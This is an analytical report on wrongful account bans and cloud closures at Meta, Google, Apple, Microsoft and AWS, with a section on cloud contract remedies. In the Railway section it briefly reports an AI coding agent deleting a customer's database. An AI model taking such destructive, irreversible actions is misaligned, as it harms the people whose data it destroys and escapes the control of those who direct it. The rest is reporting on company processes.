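Two submissions asked for more than this. SMEX wanted every user to have a right to at least one meaningful human review, whatever the accusation, by someone other than the person who made the first decision. It objected to Meta's stated policy of not restoring accounts disabled for severe violations, which leaves the people facing the worst accusations with the least chance to answer them. Skeadas and colleagues wanted a person to review the case before any permanent ban, but only for established accounts run by humans, because one person with a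 script can create hundreds of accounts a second and no company could have a person review each one.

The proposal from Skeadas and colleagues is the most workable of the three. The weakness of the Board's version is that somebody has to decide what counts as an edge case. If software decides this according to its own confidence, its most confident mistakes will never reach a person. A family video that it classifies as abuse with high confidence would not count as an edge case. The age of an account, however, doesn't depend on how the software classifies the video. SMEX's guarantee would protect new users too, but spammers could swamp it with appeals unless Meta found a way to filter them out. Meta already ensures human review in advance for some important accounts through a programme called cross-check, and in October the Oversight Board (2026) questioned why No Kings was not in it.

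The principles have a larger gap for people who could lose their data permanently. They don't include keeping an account's contents until an appeal is over or letting banned users download them, although commenters had complained about this. A company could follow every principle on appeals and still purge the account before answering the appeal. The Board's proposed transparency reports would break down bans by rule, region and language and count those that followed government requests, but the proposal doesn't include the number of successful appeals. Skeadas and colleagues had asked for both AI error rates and reversal rates.

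### The journalist's side

Slow enforcement left the journalist exposed to the threats, and the Oversight Board pointed out that a target without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse. She was in much the same position as the banned users who got their accounts back only after a newspaper contacted Meta. In its response to the ruling, SMEX argued that a reporting system that depends on personal contacts violates the principle of non-discrimination. The Board also cited a survey in which over 40% of women journalists had suffered offline harm linked to online attacks, up from 20% in 2020.

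The danger of delay is a good reason to block an account before hearing from its holder, but not to skip human review. The delay in this case arose because nobody had properly looked at the posts, and the Board thought quicker action would also have helped the account holder by giving him more chances to change his behaviour. Skeadas and colleagues suggest considering temporary restrictions while a person reviews a proposed ban. This would protect the target from new posts on that account almost at once, and an innocent owner would lose some days of use instead of the account. To do this on Instagram, Meta would have to introduce temporary suspensions, which it told the Board it doesn't use there, and employ enough reviewers to keep them short.

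### Meta's response and the next case

The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, and the ruling itself did not require Meta to do anything because the account was already gone. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised "initial responses" once it had reviewed the Board's recommendations. WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, reported in late June that Meta had not yet formally responded and had 60 days to do so. It is doubtful whether that deadline applied, because it covers formal recommendations and the Board made none. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* said it was unclear whether Meta would make any substantive changes.

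The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases. It announced one of these in December, in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). The case concerns an Instagram account that Meta disabled in February 2026. The account's profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and its name included a racial slur. According to Meta, it had posted nothing else. Two users reported the account, and a human reviewer decided that the picture broke the rules. The Board will consider how far a name or a picture can justify a permanent ban. The announcement is labelled "User Appeal", but Meta referred this case too, and the banned user never appealed.

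## Personal cloud accounts closed by Google, Microsoft and Apple

Someone who loses a Google, Microsoft or Apple account often loses much more than the posts and followers that go with a social media account. The account often holds the email address and phone number that other companies use to verify the owner's identity. In the best-known closures of 2021 to 2026, the triggers were a photo, a gift card and a hacker, and the owners appear to have done nothing wrong.

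### What one account takes with it

In 2021, Google disabled the account of Mark, a father in San Francisco, according to The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photos, as well as his Google Fi phone plan, and had to get a new number from another carrier. Without his old number and email address, he couldn't receive security codes, so he was also locked out of accounts at other companies. Cassio, a father in Houston, lost his Gmail account while buying a house. When he asked his mortgage broker to use a different email address, the broker became suspicious, and Cassio's estate agent had to vouch for him.

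An Apple account also controls hardware. Paris Buttfield-Addison, who writes books about programming for Apple devices, wrote on his blog, hey.paris (2025), that a lockout affected equipment worth more than $30,000. His Mac and iPhone still partly worked, but he called his iPad, watch, earphones and speaker completely useless. His backups did not restore the devices or the thousands of dollars' worth of software and media he had bought. Under Microsoft's *Account suspension*, the owner of a permanently suspended account also forfeits all licences, subscriptions and account balances.

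Keeping purchases and stored files in separate accounts limits the damage if one is closed. A reader who commented on TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (2025) had used one Apple account for purchases and another for iCloud, Apple's online storage. When Apple closed the purchase account, the photos in the iCloud account were safe.

### A photo for the doctor

In February 2021, Mark noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photos to track the changes. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation, and the doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection. Mark's phone had backed up the photos to Google. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that "might be illegal". A link led to a list of possible reasons, and Mark correctly guessed which one applied.

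He had once worked as an engineer on a tool for removing videos that users had flagged, so he expected a person to look at his case and clear it up. He explained the infection in his appeal. A few days later Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

By then Google had reported him, and the San Francisco police had obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages, photos and videos. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". He tried to tell Mark, but Google had shut off the phone number and email address he had for him. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He asked the investigator to tell Google he was innocent, but the investigator told him to talk to Google himself. Mark did, attaching the police report, and Google refused again. In mid-2022 it notified him that it was permanently deleting the account. Mark asked a lawyer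 about suing and decided it was probably not worth $7,000.

Cassio's case began a day after Mark's and followed the same course. He had also photographed his son at a pediatrician's request, and the police cleared him once he showed them his messages to the doctor. Google kept his account closed, although he was a paying customer.

Google stood by both decisions. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos. She said they had also found another problem in his account, a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the video, but he thought it probably showed his wife and son on an ordinary morning.

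The first flag is easy to defend. Kashmir Hill, who reported the story, saw the photos and called the decision to flag them understandable because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. The second refusal is much harder to justify, because the police had seen everything Google had on Mark and had also investigated the context. Google is free to set rules stricter than criminal law, but it never told Mark which rule a photo for a doctor had broken.

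The publicity did not help. EFF, a digital rights group, criticised Google for refusing to restore Mark's account even after the Times had contacted the company. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that Hill later said neither father had got his account back, though one had retrieved some of the data that Google had given to the police for their investigation of him.

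### Matching known images and classifying new ones

Google looks for child sexual abuse material in two ways, and only one of them could have flagged these photos. In the older method, hash matching, software computes a short code, called a hash, for every image a user uploads and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. PhotoDNA, a tool Microsoft released in 2009, finds a match even if someone has altered the picture slightly. A photo that a father took on Friday night isn't on any list, so hash matching cannot flag it unless its hash matches a listed one by a very unlikely coincidence.

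The second method is classification, which Google introduced in 2018. Google trained a classifier on suspected abuse images from users' accounts and on harmless images, to tell them apart and ignore pictures such as a child in the bath. The classifier is then used on images that nobody has seen before. But a medical photo and an abusive one can look almost the same. They differ in why someone took the picture and who was meant to see it, and even a better classifier would have only the image to work from.

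A human reviewer who sees only the image has the same problem. According to The New York Times, Google's moderators would have confirmed the flags on both fathers' photos before the company acted. The moderators had the authority to clear the fathers but lacked the medical context, at least until the fathers supplied it in their appeals.

Matching also has a weakness, because people decide what goes on the list. Staff at the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, add newly found abuse images to a database that technology companies share. If they added a medical photo by mistake, other companies could flag every copy of it as known abuse material. Mark's wife deleted her copies because she feared this. There is no evidence that it happened, and *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* (Jasper, 2022) says that Google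 checks every hash itself before using it.

Jasper, a Google vice president, also wrote that about 90% of the imagery the company reported matched known material, and that its false positive rate was "incredibly low". She gave no number. A low overall rate would in any case reveal little about new images. If matching never made a mistake and the classifier and its reviewers were wrong about 5% of new images, the overall error rate would be

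10% × 5% = 0.5%.

Google suspended about 270,000 accounts over such material in the first half of 2022. Nobody outside Google knows what share of these suspensions rested on new images. If it was the same as the share of new images among all the images, about 10%, then about 27,000 suspensions rested on them, and a 5% error rate would mean that Google suspended the accounts of 1,350 innocent people in six months.

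Those rates are invented. Unlike matching, which finds pictures that are already circulating, classification can lead the police to a child whose abuse nobody has yet noticed. In 2021 the clearinghouse alerted the authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims. That count included Mark's and Cassio's sons, so it is slightly too high.

### What Google has changed

Two months after the Times published its report, Jasper promised more detailed reasons for suspensions and an appeals process in which users could submit documents from independent professionals or the police. Google replaced its "Request Review" button with "Start Appeal" on 1 November 2022, according to its log of policy changes. Mark had already sent Google a police report, so the new process helps only if reviewers give such documents more weight than they gave his.

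In August 2022, Google refused to reconsider its closure of a Colorado mother's account. It took her weeks to find out that Google had closed it because her nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked to YouTube. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023) reports that she got the account back after four months, once the Times had raised her case, and that Google didn't tell her it was working again. The NZ Herald reports that an Australian medical worker named Watkins lost her account over a similar video, which her son had made on a classmate's dare and which Google's systems flagged within minutes.

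Google's current rules allow more leeway than Mark got. When Google finds abuse material, it may look at the surrounding content and then issue a warning, block access to certain products or close the whole account. Users can add information to their second and final appeal. Google also promises that people review all newly identified material before the company acts, but people seem to have reviewed the two fathers' photos too.

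PiunikaWeb (2026) reported a more recent complaint from a user whose account Google temporarily disabled after a WhatsApp backup that included baptism and swimming pool photos from 15 years earlier. The user said Google removed files without identifying them and rejected the appeal in ten minutes. Nobody has confirmed this independently. If the report is accurate, the user received a milder penalty than Mark but no better explanation.

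### A gift card that locked an Apple account

Buttfield-Addison had held his Apple account for about 25 years. In December 2025 he tried to redeem a $500 Apple gift card from a major retailer to pay for his iCloud storage. The code failed, and the retailer suspected someone had compromised the card and agreed to replace it. Shortly afterwards, Apple closed his account.

A thief had probably handled the card. A reader commenting on TidBITS's *Compromised Apple Gift Card Saga Ends Well, but Risks Remain* (2025) describes a common version of this fraud, in which thieves take cards from a shop display, copy the hidden codes, damage the printed ones and put the cards back. When a customer pays, the shop activates the card, and the thief spends the money first. Apple's fraud systems check for numbers that someone has already redeemed, among other signs. The thief's redemption looks normal, so these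 checks tend to flag the victim, who tries the code later and fails. Apple has reason to be wary, since some buyers are presumably accomplices, but a failed code alone can't distinguish them from victims. Another reader pointed out that shops in Germany print the code on the receipt after payment, so there is no code on the shelf to steal.

Apple's support staff wouldn't tell Buttfield-Addison why the company had closed the account. When he asked them to escalate the case, they replied that "an additional escalation won't lead to a different outcome". One suggested that he go to Apple's Sydney office to plead his case. A senior adviser told him to open a new account, but he worried that Apple might link it to the old one and treat it as an attempt to dodge the ban. He also couldn't use Apple's secure service for sending documents, because it required a working Apple account. Friends who worked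 at Apple tried to help but couldn't.

He published his story on 13 December, and several widely read technology sites covered it. Someone from Apple's Executive Relations team contacted him the next day, and on 18 December told him the problem was fixed. The representative said that someone had already redeemed the card, and advised him to buy gift cards only from Apple. According to TidBITS, some former Apple support advisers have said that one failed card was probably not the only cause. They may be right, since Apple never explained the case publicly, but the company did restore the account.

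His case isn't unique. A search of Apple's support forums for "gift card disabled" returned more than a thousand discussions. Many of them are about other kinds of scams, so the number of discussions can't be used to estimate how many accounts were wrongly closed.

### The "irreversible" Microsoft suspension

On 14 July 2026, Joshua Khane, a Dutch streamer, wrote on X that Microsoft had deleted his account and his OneDrive, the company's online storage. He had opened the account in 2001, and it held his son's baby pictures and games that had cost him thousands of euros.

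Notebookcheck's *Microsoft deletes user's account after it was hacked* describes an email from Microsoft that the account's owner, Khane, posted. Microsoft wrote that it had confirmed that an intruder had accessed the account and changed its security information. Its policies did not let it reverse those changes, so it had permanently suspended the account to prevent further misuse. It added that the decision was irreversible and that, because of encryption, even its engineers could not recover files from a permanently closed account. Khane admitted that he had never turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

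His post drew about 4.7 million views, according to Pure Xbox's *Xbox Responds To Devastated Fan Who Lost All Their Games* (2026). Microsoft replied publicly on 15 July, according to Cope's *Microsoft keeps proving you own NOTHING with them* (2026). It apologised and said it had "been working to restore access to your purchases". It didn't mention the files, but by 16 July Khane had everything back, including the photos (TechSpot, 2026).

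The first reports of 25 years of lost files were therefore wrong, and so was Microsoft's email. The email may have been a template describing what happens after a purge, sent to Khane before there had been one, which would make it an error rather than a lie. Either way, most people who are told that their files no longer exist will stop asking for them, and some may stop while the files are still there.

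Microsoft has a good reason to limit what its support staff can do, because a hacker could pose as an account's owner and ask them to replace its security details. But the limit also leaves real owners with no recourse once a hacker has changed those details. In May 2026, a user named Varga (2026) asked on Microsoft's help site how to recover a hijacked profile. The AI-generated answer was that support "cannot override this" if the recovery form kept failing. Two months later, someone at Microsoft did override it for Khane. He said "They won't bring back your account if you're a nobody" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Restores Player's 25-Year-Old Account After Nuking It Due to Hacker* (2026).

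A Brazilian Xbox player had just got his hijacked account back by suing Microsoft, without going viral. After three months, a court ordered the company to restore the account with all its purchases and pay him $400. TechSpot reports that the automated message calling his account unrecoverable was almost identical to Khane's.

Other users have reported making no progress with Microsoft. In *Microsoft locked my account for 9 months*, Titova (2026) wrote that Microsoft had locked her out of OneDrive in June 2025 for abuse of Skype, its old calling service, which she had not used for at least six months. Support required a login, so she had to contact it from a different account. The Reddit user in Tom's Hardware's *User says access to '30 years of photos and work' in OneDrive* had filed Microsoft's form 18 times without a response. Both reports give only the user's side, and Microsoft may have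 had reasons that it didn't give.

### Appeals, downloads and deletion dates

Google and Microsoft publish rules for closed accounts. The Apple column in this table records what happened to Buttfield-Addison, which may differ from Apple's written terms.

| | Google | Microsoft | Apple, in Buttfield-Addison's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Two at most for child exploitation and some other violations | Online form, with an answer in about 14 days | Support refused to escalate; Executive Relations restored the account |
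| Download during the ban | Sometimes, but Google may refuse after the gravest violations | Suspension page offers none | Login errors blocked his photo library |
| Time to purge | No date: the account is "considered for deletion" | Suspension page gives no date | He reported no date |

The most important omission is when deletion begins after a ban. Google's retention policy gives much the same timetable as Google Cloud's for data that users delete themselves, but a banned user doesn't know when Google will start that process or whether it already has. AWS gives its business customers a set number of days. According to Pixel Envy, the Colorado mother recovered her account after Google should have erased it, so these companies may keep data for longer than they admit, but users can't rely on that.

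Google may also suspend an account without notice. Under the terms of Google Drive, it gives users a warning, a reason and a chance to respond before a suspension "when reasonably possible", but it makes exceptions where this could harm someone, expose Google to liability or compromise an investigation. All three exceptions could apply to an accusation of child abuse. Users in the EU may have further options, although the EU's strongest appeal rights cover platforms that publish content, not private storage.

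### What the law prevents a company from returning

US law requires a company that finds apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the national clearinghouse, but doesn't require the company to search for it. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, the company must preserve what it reported for a year, up from 90 days, so that the police can obtain it. A company that returned such an image to the account holder could be committing a crime, and no appeals process can remove that risk while the image is still under suspicion.

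These duties apply to the reported material and did not oblige Google to withhold Mark's contacts, calendar or ten years of email. Jason Scott, a digital archivist quoted in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*, argues that companies should have to give users their data even after closing an account for breaking the rules. Google could object that its search of an account might miss other illegal images, and that a real abuser's messages could help him find his victims again. This objection is strong during an investigation, but it was weak in Mark's case after the police had examined the whole account and found no crime. Contacts and calendars are also easy to separate from pictures.

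In a case like Mark's, the flagged photo can outlast every other picture in the account. Google keeps reported images for as long as the law requires or for as long as it needs them to improve its detection technology, whichever is longer. It removes the link to the user's account from images it keeps to improve detection. If Google never accepts that the flag was a mistake, it could also continue using the photo to train its classifier to recognize abuse.

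## Business cloud accounts closed by AWS and Google Cloud

Companies that rent computing from AWS or Google Cloud have a commercial contract, and the biggest also have an account manager. They can lose more than most individuals because their customers' websites and records may be on the rented machines. Google Cloud deleted a pension fund's systems in 2024, AWS closed an individual developer's account in 2025, and Google Cloud suspended a hosting company's account in 2026. All three customers recovered most or all of their data, but in very different ways.

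### A five-day deadline

Abdelkader Boudih, a software developer in Morocco known as Seuros, had been an AWS customer for ten years. He writes free tools for other programmers, and he kept years of unpublished work on AWS, including a programming book. On 10 July 2025 AWS asked him to verify his account within five days, only two of which he counted as working days. According to Seuros' *AWS Restored My Account*, the request came from a no-reply Amazon address, Gmail filed it with promotional mail, and he noticed it by chance while bored at a clinic.

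*AWS Data Crisis* (Hunt, 2025) reports that the verification form expired before Boudih could respond, and that AWS then sent a second form requiring identification and a utility bill. He submitted both. AWS replied that it couldn't read the document and closed the account a day later, which left him about a day to find the problem and send a better file.

Boudih then tried to find out whether his data still existed. Support staff asked him for five-star reviews but gave him no clear answer for days. Eventually they wrote that he had not completed the verification in time and that "the resources on the account were terminated". Boudih understood that this happened on 15 July. If he was right, completing the second form could not have saved his data, because AWS had already erased it when it requested his documents.

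The message also contradicted AWS's documentation, which, as Hunt notes, allows 90 days between closing an account and deleting its data. On that timetable, Boudih should have had until October.

In a statement that Hunt quotes, AWS said that it had given "an advance warning of the potential account suspension", that it had followed its standard security procedure for accounts that fail verification, and that it was "incorrect to claim this was because of a system error or accident". Boudih had complained of losing his account "without warning", but AWS was right about the warning, because he had received the request of 10 July. However, the statement was about a suspension, and Boudih was complaining about a deletion. Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned* points out that AWS never explained the apparent termination that followed so soon afterwards.

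*Suspended AWS Account* (2026), a post on AWS's help forum, describes another customer who missed an email from AWS. The customer found the verification request in a spam folder, submitted identity and payment documents on 29 May 2026, and received confirmation that AWS had them. The account was still suspended when the customer posted. This is one customer's unconfirmed report, but AWS could reduce the risk with little effort by repeating such requests through a second channel before the deadline.

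### Stopped or terminated

AWS restored Boudih's account on 6 August. Stopping an instance, or rented virtual computer, switches it off but keeps its disks, while terminating an instance deletes it. Boudih had explained this difference to support staff, who still insisted that everything was terminated. He found his instances stopped, and when he started them, they came back online with their storage.

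His database had been terminated, but a snapshot of it survived, dated 19 July, four days after AWS had supposedly terminated everything.

The snapshot is better evidence than the stopped instances that support was wrong. An AWS team had already been working on the account by the time Boudih saw the instances, so the team might have rebuilt them. Boudih also considered the possibility that AWS can secretly recover terminated machines. Given the snapshot's date, the database must still have existed on 19 July, whether the snapshot was a routine daily backup, as he believes, or a final copy that the system made when it removed the database.

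Boudih accused the support staff of "gaslighting" him but also said they might have believed what they wrote. A support agent who sees only the word "terminated" may not know whether it refers to the account, the machines or the data. An agent in that position could still have replied that they didn't know.

The wrong answer also affected other people. A call centre with 60 women working remotely lost its server room to water damage and asked Boudih to restore its systems from his backups. He had the backups, but the encryption keys were on an AWS instance he couldn't reach. Boudih also permanently lost his last few weeks of work, partly because some encryption keys had not synchronised.

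### The linked payer and the insider's story

According to the explanation Boudih eventually got from inside AWS, a client had offered to cover his AWS costs, which linked his resources to the client's account. When the client stopped paying, AWS's systems acted against everything under that payer, including Boudih's machines. AWS could not separate the two accounts while they were closed, so its staff had to restore both. Boudih could then unlink his account with a single command, and AWS could close the client's again.

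This explanation comes from an AWS employee's emails as Boudih reports them, and AWS has not published its own findings. AWS's statement mentions only the failed verification. Both explanations may be true, since a payer's default could have prompted AWS to verify Boudih's identity. He wrote on his blog, Seuros, that the payer was a company backed by the startup investor Y Combinator, and that AWS had seen no problem with the arrangement for a year. AWS also asked him what he used the account for and what his future plans were, and those questions would be odd if the only problem was an unpaid invoice.

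Boudih never learned why AWS didn't charge the credit card he had on file. He had heard that the client owed about $200, but he never found out the actual amount. Even if a provider is entitled to stop serving an unpaid account, it loses little by first giving the person whose data is at risk a chance to pay the bill.

A stranger who contacted Boudih on Discord claimed to work at AWS and said that its Middle East and North Africa division had been running a trial on dormant and low-activity accounts. According to this person, a developer mistyped the option for a dry run, in which a program lists what it would delete without deleting it, and the program deleted live accounts.

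Nobody has proved this story. Boudih was impressed that the stranger knew his account number and details of his configuration, but that would show at most that the stranger had seen his account data. He also thought the restoration made the story more plausible, but the linked payer explains the closure just as well, and it also explains why AWS had to restore a second company's account to restore his.

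### One employee against nine agents

Boudih published his complaint on 2 August. Two days later he received an email from Tarus Balog, who worked in AWS's open-source strategy and marketing team and had no role in customer support. Balog wrote that he was "not optimistic", because he couldn't imagine AWS telling a customer that data was gone if it wasn't. By 5 August Balog had taken the case to a vice president and obtained a "Severity 2" ticket, the most urgent kind that ordinary employees could expect to see. More than 50 internal emails followed, and AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, learned of the case. AWS had restored the account by the next morning.

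Nine support agents had dealt with Boudih before that, all writing from the same no-reply address. Most obviously, they lacked information about his data, as none of them told him that his machines or his database might have survived. They probably also lacked authority, since the repair needed a vice president's attention and work on another customer's account. Balog had neither the information nor the authority when he started, but he took responsibility for the case and kept going until he found people who had both. None of the nine agents seems to have taken responsibility for the case in this way, and each could answer the latest message and leave the rest to a colleague. A case can get lost in the same way when an AI agent hands it over to staff.

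AWS could have restored the account all along. In Adventures in OSS's *Amazon Web Services* (2026), Balog wrote that all he did was "poke the right bear", and that the support team did the rest. This means the team needed someone from marketing to tell it that the account needed attention.

Boudih insisted that "viral pressure" was not why he got his data back, but that is hard to reconcile with the sequence of events. Balog learned of the case from the blog post, and told Boudih that people in leadership had seen it. Boudih thanked a moderator of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, for approving the post that had "ultimately led to the fix". Balog's kindness was probably necessary, but so was the publicity, as it was for Camille Hanson at Meta and Joshua Khane at Microsoft.

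AWS started a formal internal review, called a "Correction of Error", to prevent a repeat. Ten months later, Seuros' *AWS Fired the One Employee Who Gave a Damn* (2026) reported that AWS had announced no outcome, so customers don't know whether a client's unpaid bill can still take their account down. AWS had just dismissed Balog, who described the restoration as his proudest achievement of the past year. Colleagues had thanked him for it, but he thought senior management had lost interest once the case was closed. Neither Boudih nor Balog claims that the restoration led to the dismissal.

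### UniSuper's blank parameter

In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a large part of the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund that invested more than A$135 billion for over 647,000 members. Google published the cause later that month.

The deletion resulted from a setup mistake a year earlier. In early 2023, Google's staff used an internal tool to create a "private cloud" for UniSuper, a group of machines reserved for one customer. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that they left one parameter blank, so the tool applied a default fixed term of one year, which nobody knew about at the time. When the year ended, the system automatically deleted the private cloud.

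Google gave UniSuper no warning before deleting its systems by mistake, because it sent warnings only before deletions that customers had requested. The expiry date was set a year in advance, so there was time to alert someone.

Google also wrote that its operators "followed internal control protocols". If so, stricter compliance with those protocols would not have prevented the deletion. The fault was in a tool that treated an empty field as an instruction to delete everything after a year. Google withdrew the tool, changed the deletion behaviour and manually checked every other private cloud of this kind for the same problem.

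UniSuper (2024) said in a joint statement with Google that it had duplicated its systems in "two geographies" and the deletion had affected both. Google's later report describes two zones within a single region. UniSuper's website refers readers to that report for clarification, so Google's description is probably more accurate. In either case, the duplicates protected UniSuper against a fire or a power cut at one site but not against an instruction to delete the whole private cloud.

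UniSuper's backups survived. According to the joint statement, the backups that helped were those UniSuper kept with another provider, while Google credited backups in its own storage service and third-party backup software. Both accounts place the backups outside the private cloud that Google had deleted. Staff from both companies worked around the clock to rebuild hundreds of virtual machines, databases and applications. According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, the fund's online services were down for nine days.

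The deletion was therefore not strictly irreversible, in large part because of UniSuper's own precautions. Google's report listed soft deletion, advance notice and human involvement among the safeguards the company uses "as appropriate", but did not describe any of them delaying this deletion. The joint statement said that backups had "minimised data loss", but did not make clear whether UniSuper lost any data.

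### Google Cloud suspends Railway

Railway hosts other companies' websites and databases on its own hardware and on machines rented from AWS and Google Cloud. It has about three million users. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account and took the whole service down. In a separate incident, an AI coding agent deleted a customer's database through Railway's interface.

Railway says in *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) that Google incorrectly suspended its account as part of an automated action against many accounts, without contacting the individual customers beforehand.

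| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures |
| 22:19 | Engineers identify the suspension as the cause |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent ticket and contacts its Google account manager |
| 22:29 | Google restores access, but machines and disks remain offline |
| 22:35 | Customers' sites on AWS and Railway's own hardware start to fail |
| 23:54 | All disks are ready again |
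| 01:38 | The network is working again |
| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard and programming interface are fully working |
| 06:14 | Railway ends active repairs and monitors the service |

Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, which can't be right if their engineers had already identified it at 22:19. It more likely happened at or shortly before 22:10. If so, Google reversed its decision in about 20 minutes, but the outage lasted roughly eight hours.

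Once access was restored, Railway still had to wait for disks, machines and network connections to come back, and then restart its own services in order. The failure had also spread to machines that Google did not control. Railway's edge proxies, the computers that receive visitors' requests and pass them to the right server, relied on a list of addresses kept on Google Cloud. When their temporary copy of the list expired, nobody could reach the sites on AWS and on Railway's hardware, though those sites were still running. Later in the night, a flood of repeated requests led GitHub, where many developers store their code, to limit Railway's connections, so some users couldn't log in.

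Railway accepted responsibility for its dependence on Google Cloud, which it said it would keep only as a backup for the systems that carry customers' traffic. Accepting responsibility was fair to its customers, who had paid Railway to stay online, but it doesn't show whether Google had a good reason to suspend the account.

#### Google's reasons

Google made no public statement about the cause, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Google Cloud had detected a surge of abuse across many accounts, mainly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users that it might lock them out.

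Railway said it received no such warning. Google may have sent one to an address nobody at Railway monitored, or warned other users but not Railway. The two companies could settle this by producing the email or confirming that there wasn't one.

Neither company has said why Railway was singled out. Angelo Saraceno, a Railway engineer, suspected that it had triggered an enforcement rule. A hosting company is vulnerable to this kind of mistake because it runs other people's code under its own name. If a user mined cryptocurrency, for example, the activity could look like Railway's. That would be a reason to stop that user's program, but a poor reason to disconnect three million people. This explanation is a guess, however, and InfoQ goes too far in stating that nothing Railway did triggered the suspension.

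Google has repeatedly suspended access for another small company, SSLMate, since 2024, according to agwa.name's *Google Suspended SSLMate's Cloud Account Again*. SSLMate connects to its customers' Google Cloud accounts using a method that its founder based on a suggestion in Google's documentation. If an appeal clears a customer without changing whatever triggered the suspension, the same lawful activity can trigger another.

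Railway had much better access to Google than Boudih had to AWS. It spends about $2 million a month on Google Cloud, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again* (2026), and it got its account back seven minutes after filing a ticket, but without an explanation. In *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage*, Sharwood (2026) quotes Saraceno as saying that "our contacts at Google were confused" and reports his complaint that Google's support team took an hour to engage. Both times could be correct if the account manager or an automatic process lifted the suspension before the support team responded, but Railway hasn't said who lifted it.

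#### Railway's own customers

Railway's customers had no contract with Google for these services and could not appeal to it. Some had chosen Railway so that they wouldn't have to manage a cloud provider themselves. Customers also couldn't retrieve their database backups during the outage, because the dashboard and the programming interface were both down. InfoQ reports that one customer, who ran software for other businesses, made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud after what they called "too many mishaps and shortcomings".

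A backup that a customer can reach only through the failed service is of little use during the failure. It still protects against permanent loss, and seems to have done so here, since Railway reported no deleted customer databases. But a business that must be back online within hours needs a copy elsewhere and the skill to run its software there.

### How long a suspended project survives

Google Cloud's rules leave much more time to object to a suspension than Boudih thought he had. A project is Google's container for a customer's machines and data. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google shuts down everything running in a suspended project and emails the owner instructions for appealing. It marks the project for deletion after nine months and erases it about 30 days later, though it deletes some contents, including stored files, "much sooner" once the project is marked.

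Google tells Cloud customers that it usually answers appeals within two business days, which is fast enough to save the data but slow for a business whose website is down. If Railway had waited two full days for Google to lift the suspension, its customers would have been offline for at least six times as long as they were.

The nine-month period doesn't protect customers whose billing accounts Google suspends over a missed payment or suspected fraud. If the problem continues for "a protracted period", Google may remove their resources permanently. The guidelines don't define that period in days.

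A business can also lose its systems because of something in an employee's private life. If Google disables the personal account of a project's only owner, it suspends the project too. If Mark, the father who photographed his son for a doctor, had been the sole owner of a company's project, the company could have gone offline over that photo. Google recommends naming at least two owners, which prevents this at no cost. It also advises customers to make sure its compliance emails don't go to spam.

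Google Cloud says it notifies customers affected by abuse and tries to keep its interventions from harming their critical work. Whether or not Railway received a warning, Google Cloud's intervention that night harmed Railway's critical work.

### What a cloud contract offers afterwards

Cloud contracts usually cover failures with service credits, a liability cap and termination clauses. Providers word these differently, and large customers can negotiate their own terms, so the figures below are illustrations, not the terms of the three customers' contracts.

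A service credit is a discount on a later bill. The provider promises that a service will be available for a certain share of the month and owes a credit if it falls short. Railway's eight hours of downtime in May, which has 744 hours, would leave availability of

(744 − 8) ÷ 744 ≈ 98.9%.

If the contract promised 99.9% uptime and gave a 25% credit for anything under 99%, Railway would get $500,000 off a monthly bill of $2 million, or about 17 cents for each of its three million users. Customers often have to claim credits within a deadline, and many contracts exclude downtime that results from a suspension the contract permits. The dispute would then be about whether Google was entitled to suspend the account, and Google has the records that would show why it did.

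Credits are particularly poor compensation for lost data. A nine-day outage like UniSuper's would reduce availability to about 71% for the month and might earn a credit for the whole month's fee, but the credit would be the same whether the customer recovered every record or none.

A liability cap limits what the provider must pay if the customer sues, often to the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Under that formula, someone who pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, while a company with Railway's bill could recover up to $24 million. The cap depends on the size of the bill, even though ten years of work may be stored for a few dollars a month. A customer in Boudih's position might recover even less, because if somebody else had been paying his bill for a year, a provider could argue that he had paid nothing and that the cap was close to zero. Many contracts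 also exclude liability for lost profits or lost data.

Providers have a reasonable case for capping their liability. They don't know what a rented machine is used for, and if they had to insure every customer's whole business, everyone would pay more. Customers know the value of their own data and can keep another copy. This argument is strong for a failed disk, an ordinary risk that both sides can plan for, but weaker when the provider deletes the data by mistake, since only the provider could have prevented that. Some legal systems refuse to enforce a cap after deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, but the customer would have to prove such conduct, largely from the provider's internal records.

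An account holder's own customers have less to claim. The call centre that needed Boudih's encryption keys was his client and probably had no contract with AWS covering those keys. Railway's customers would ordinarily have to claim from Railway, subject to any cap in its terms, and Railway would then have to recover the money from Google.

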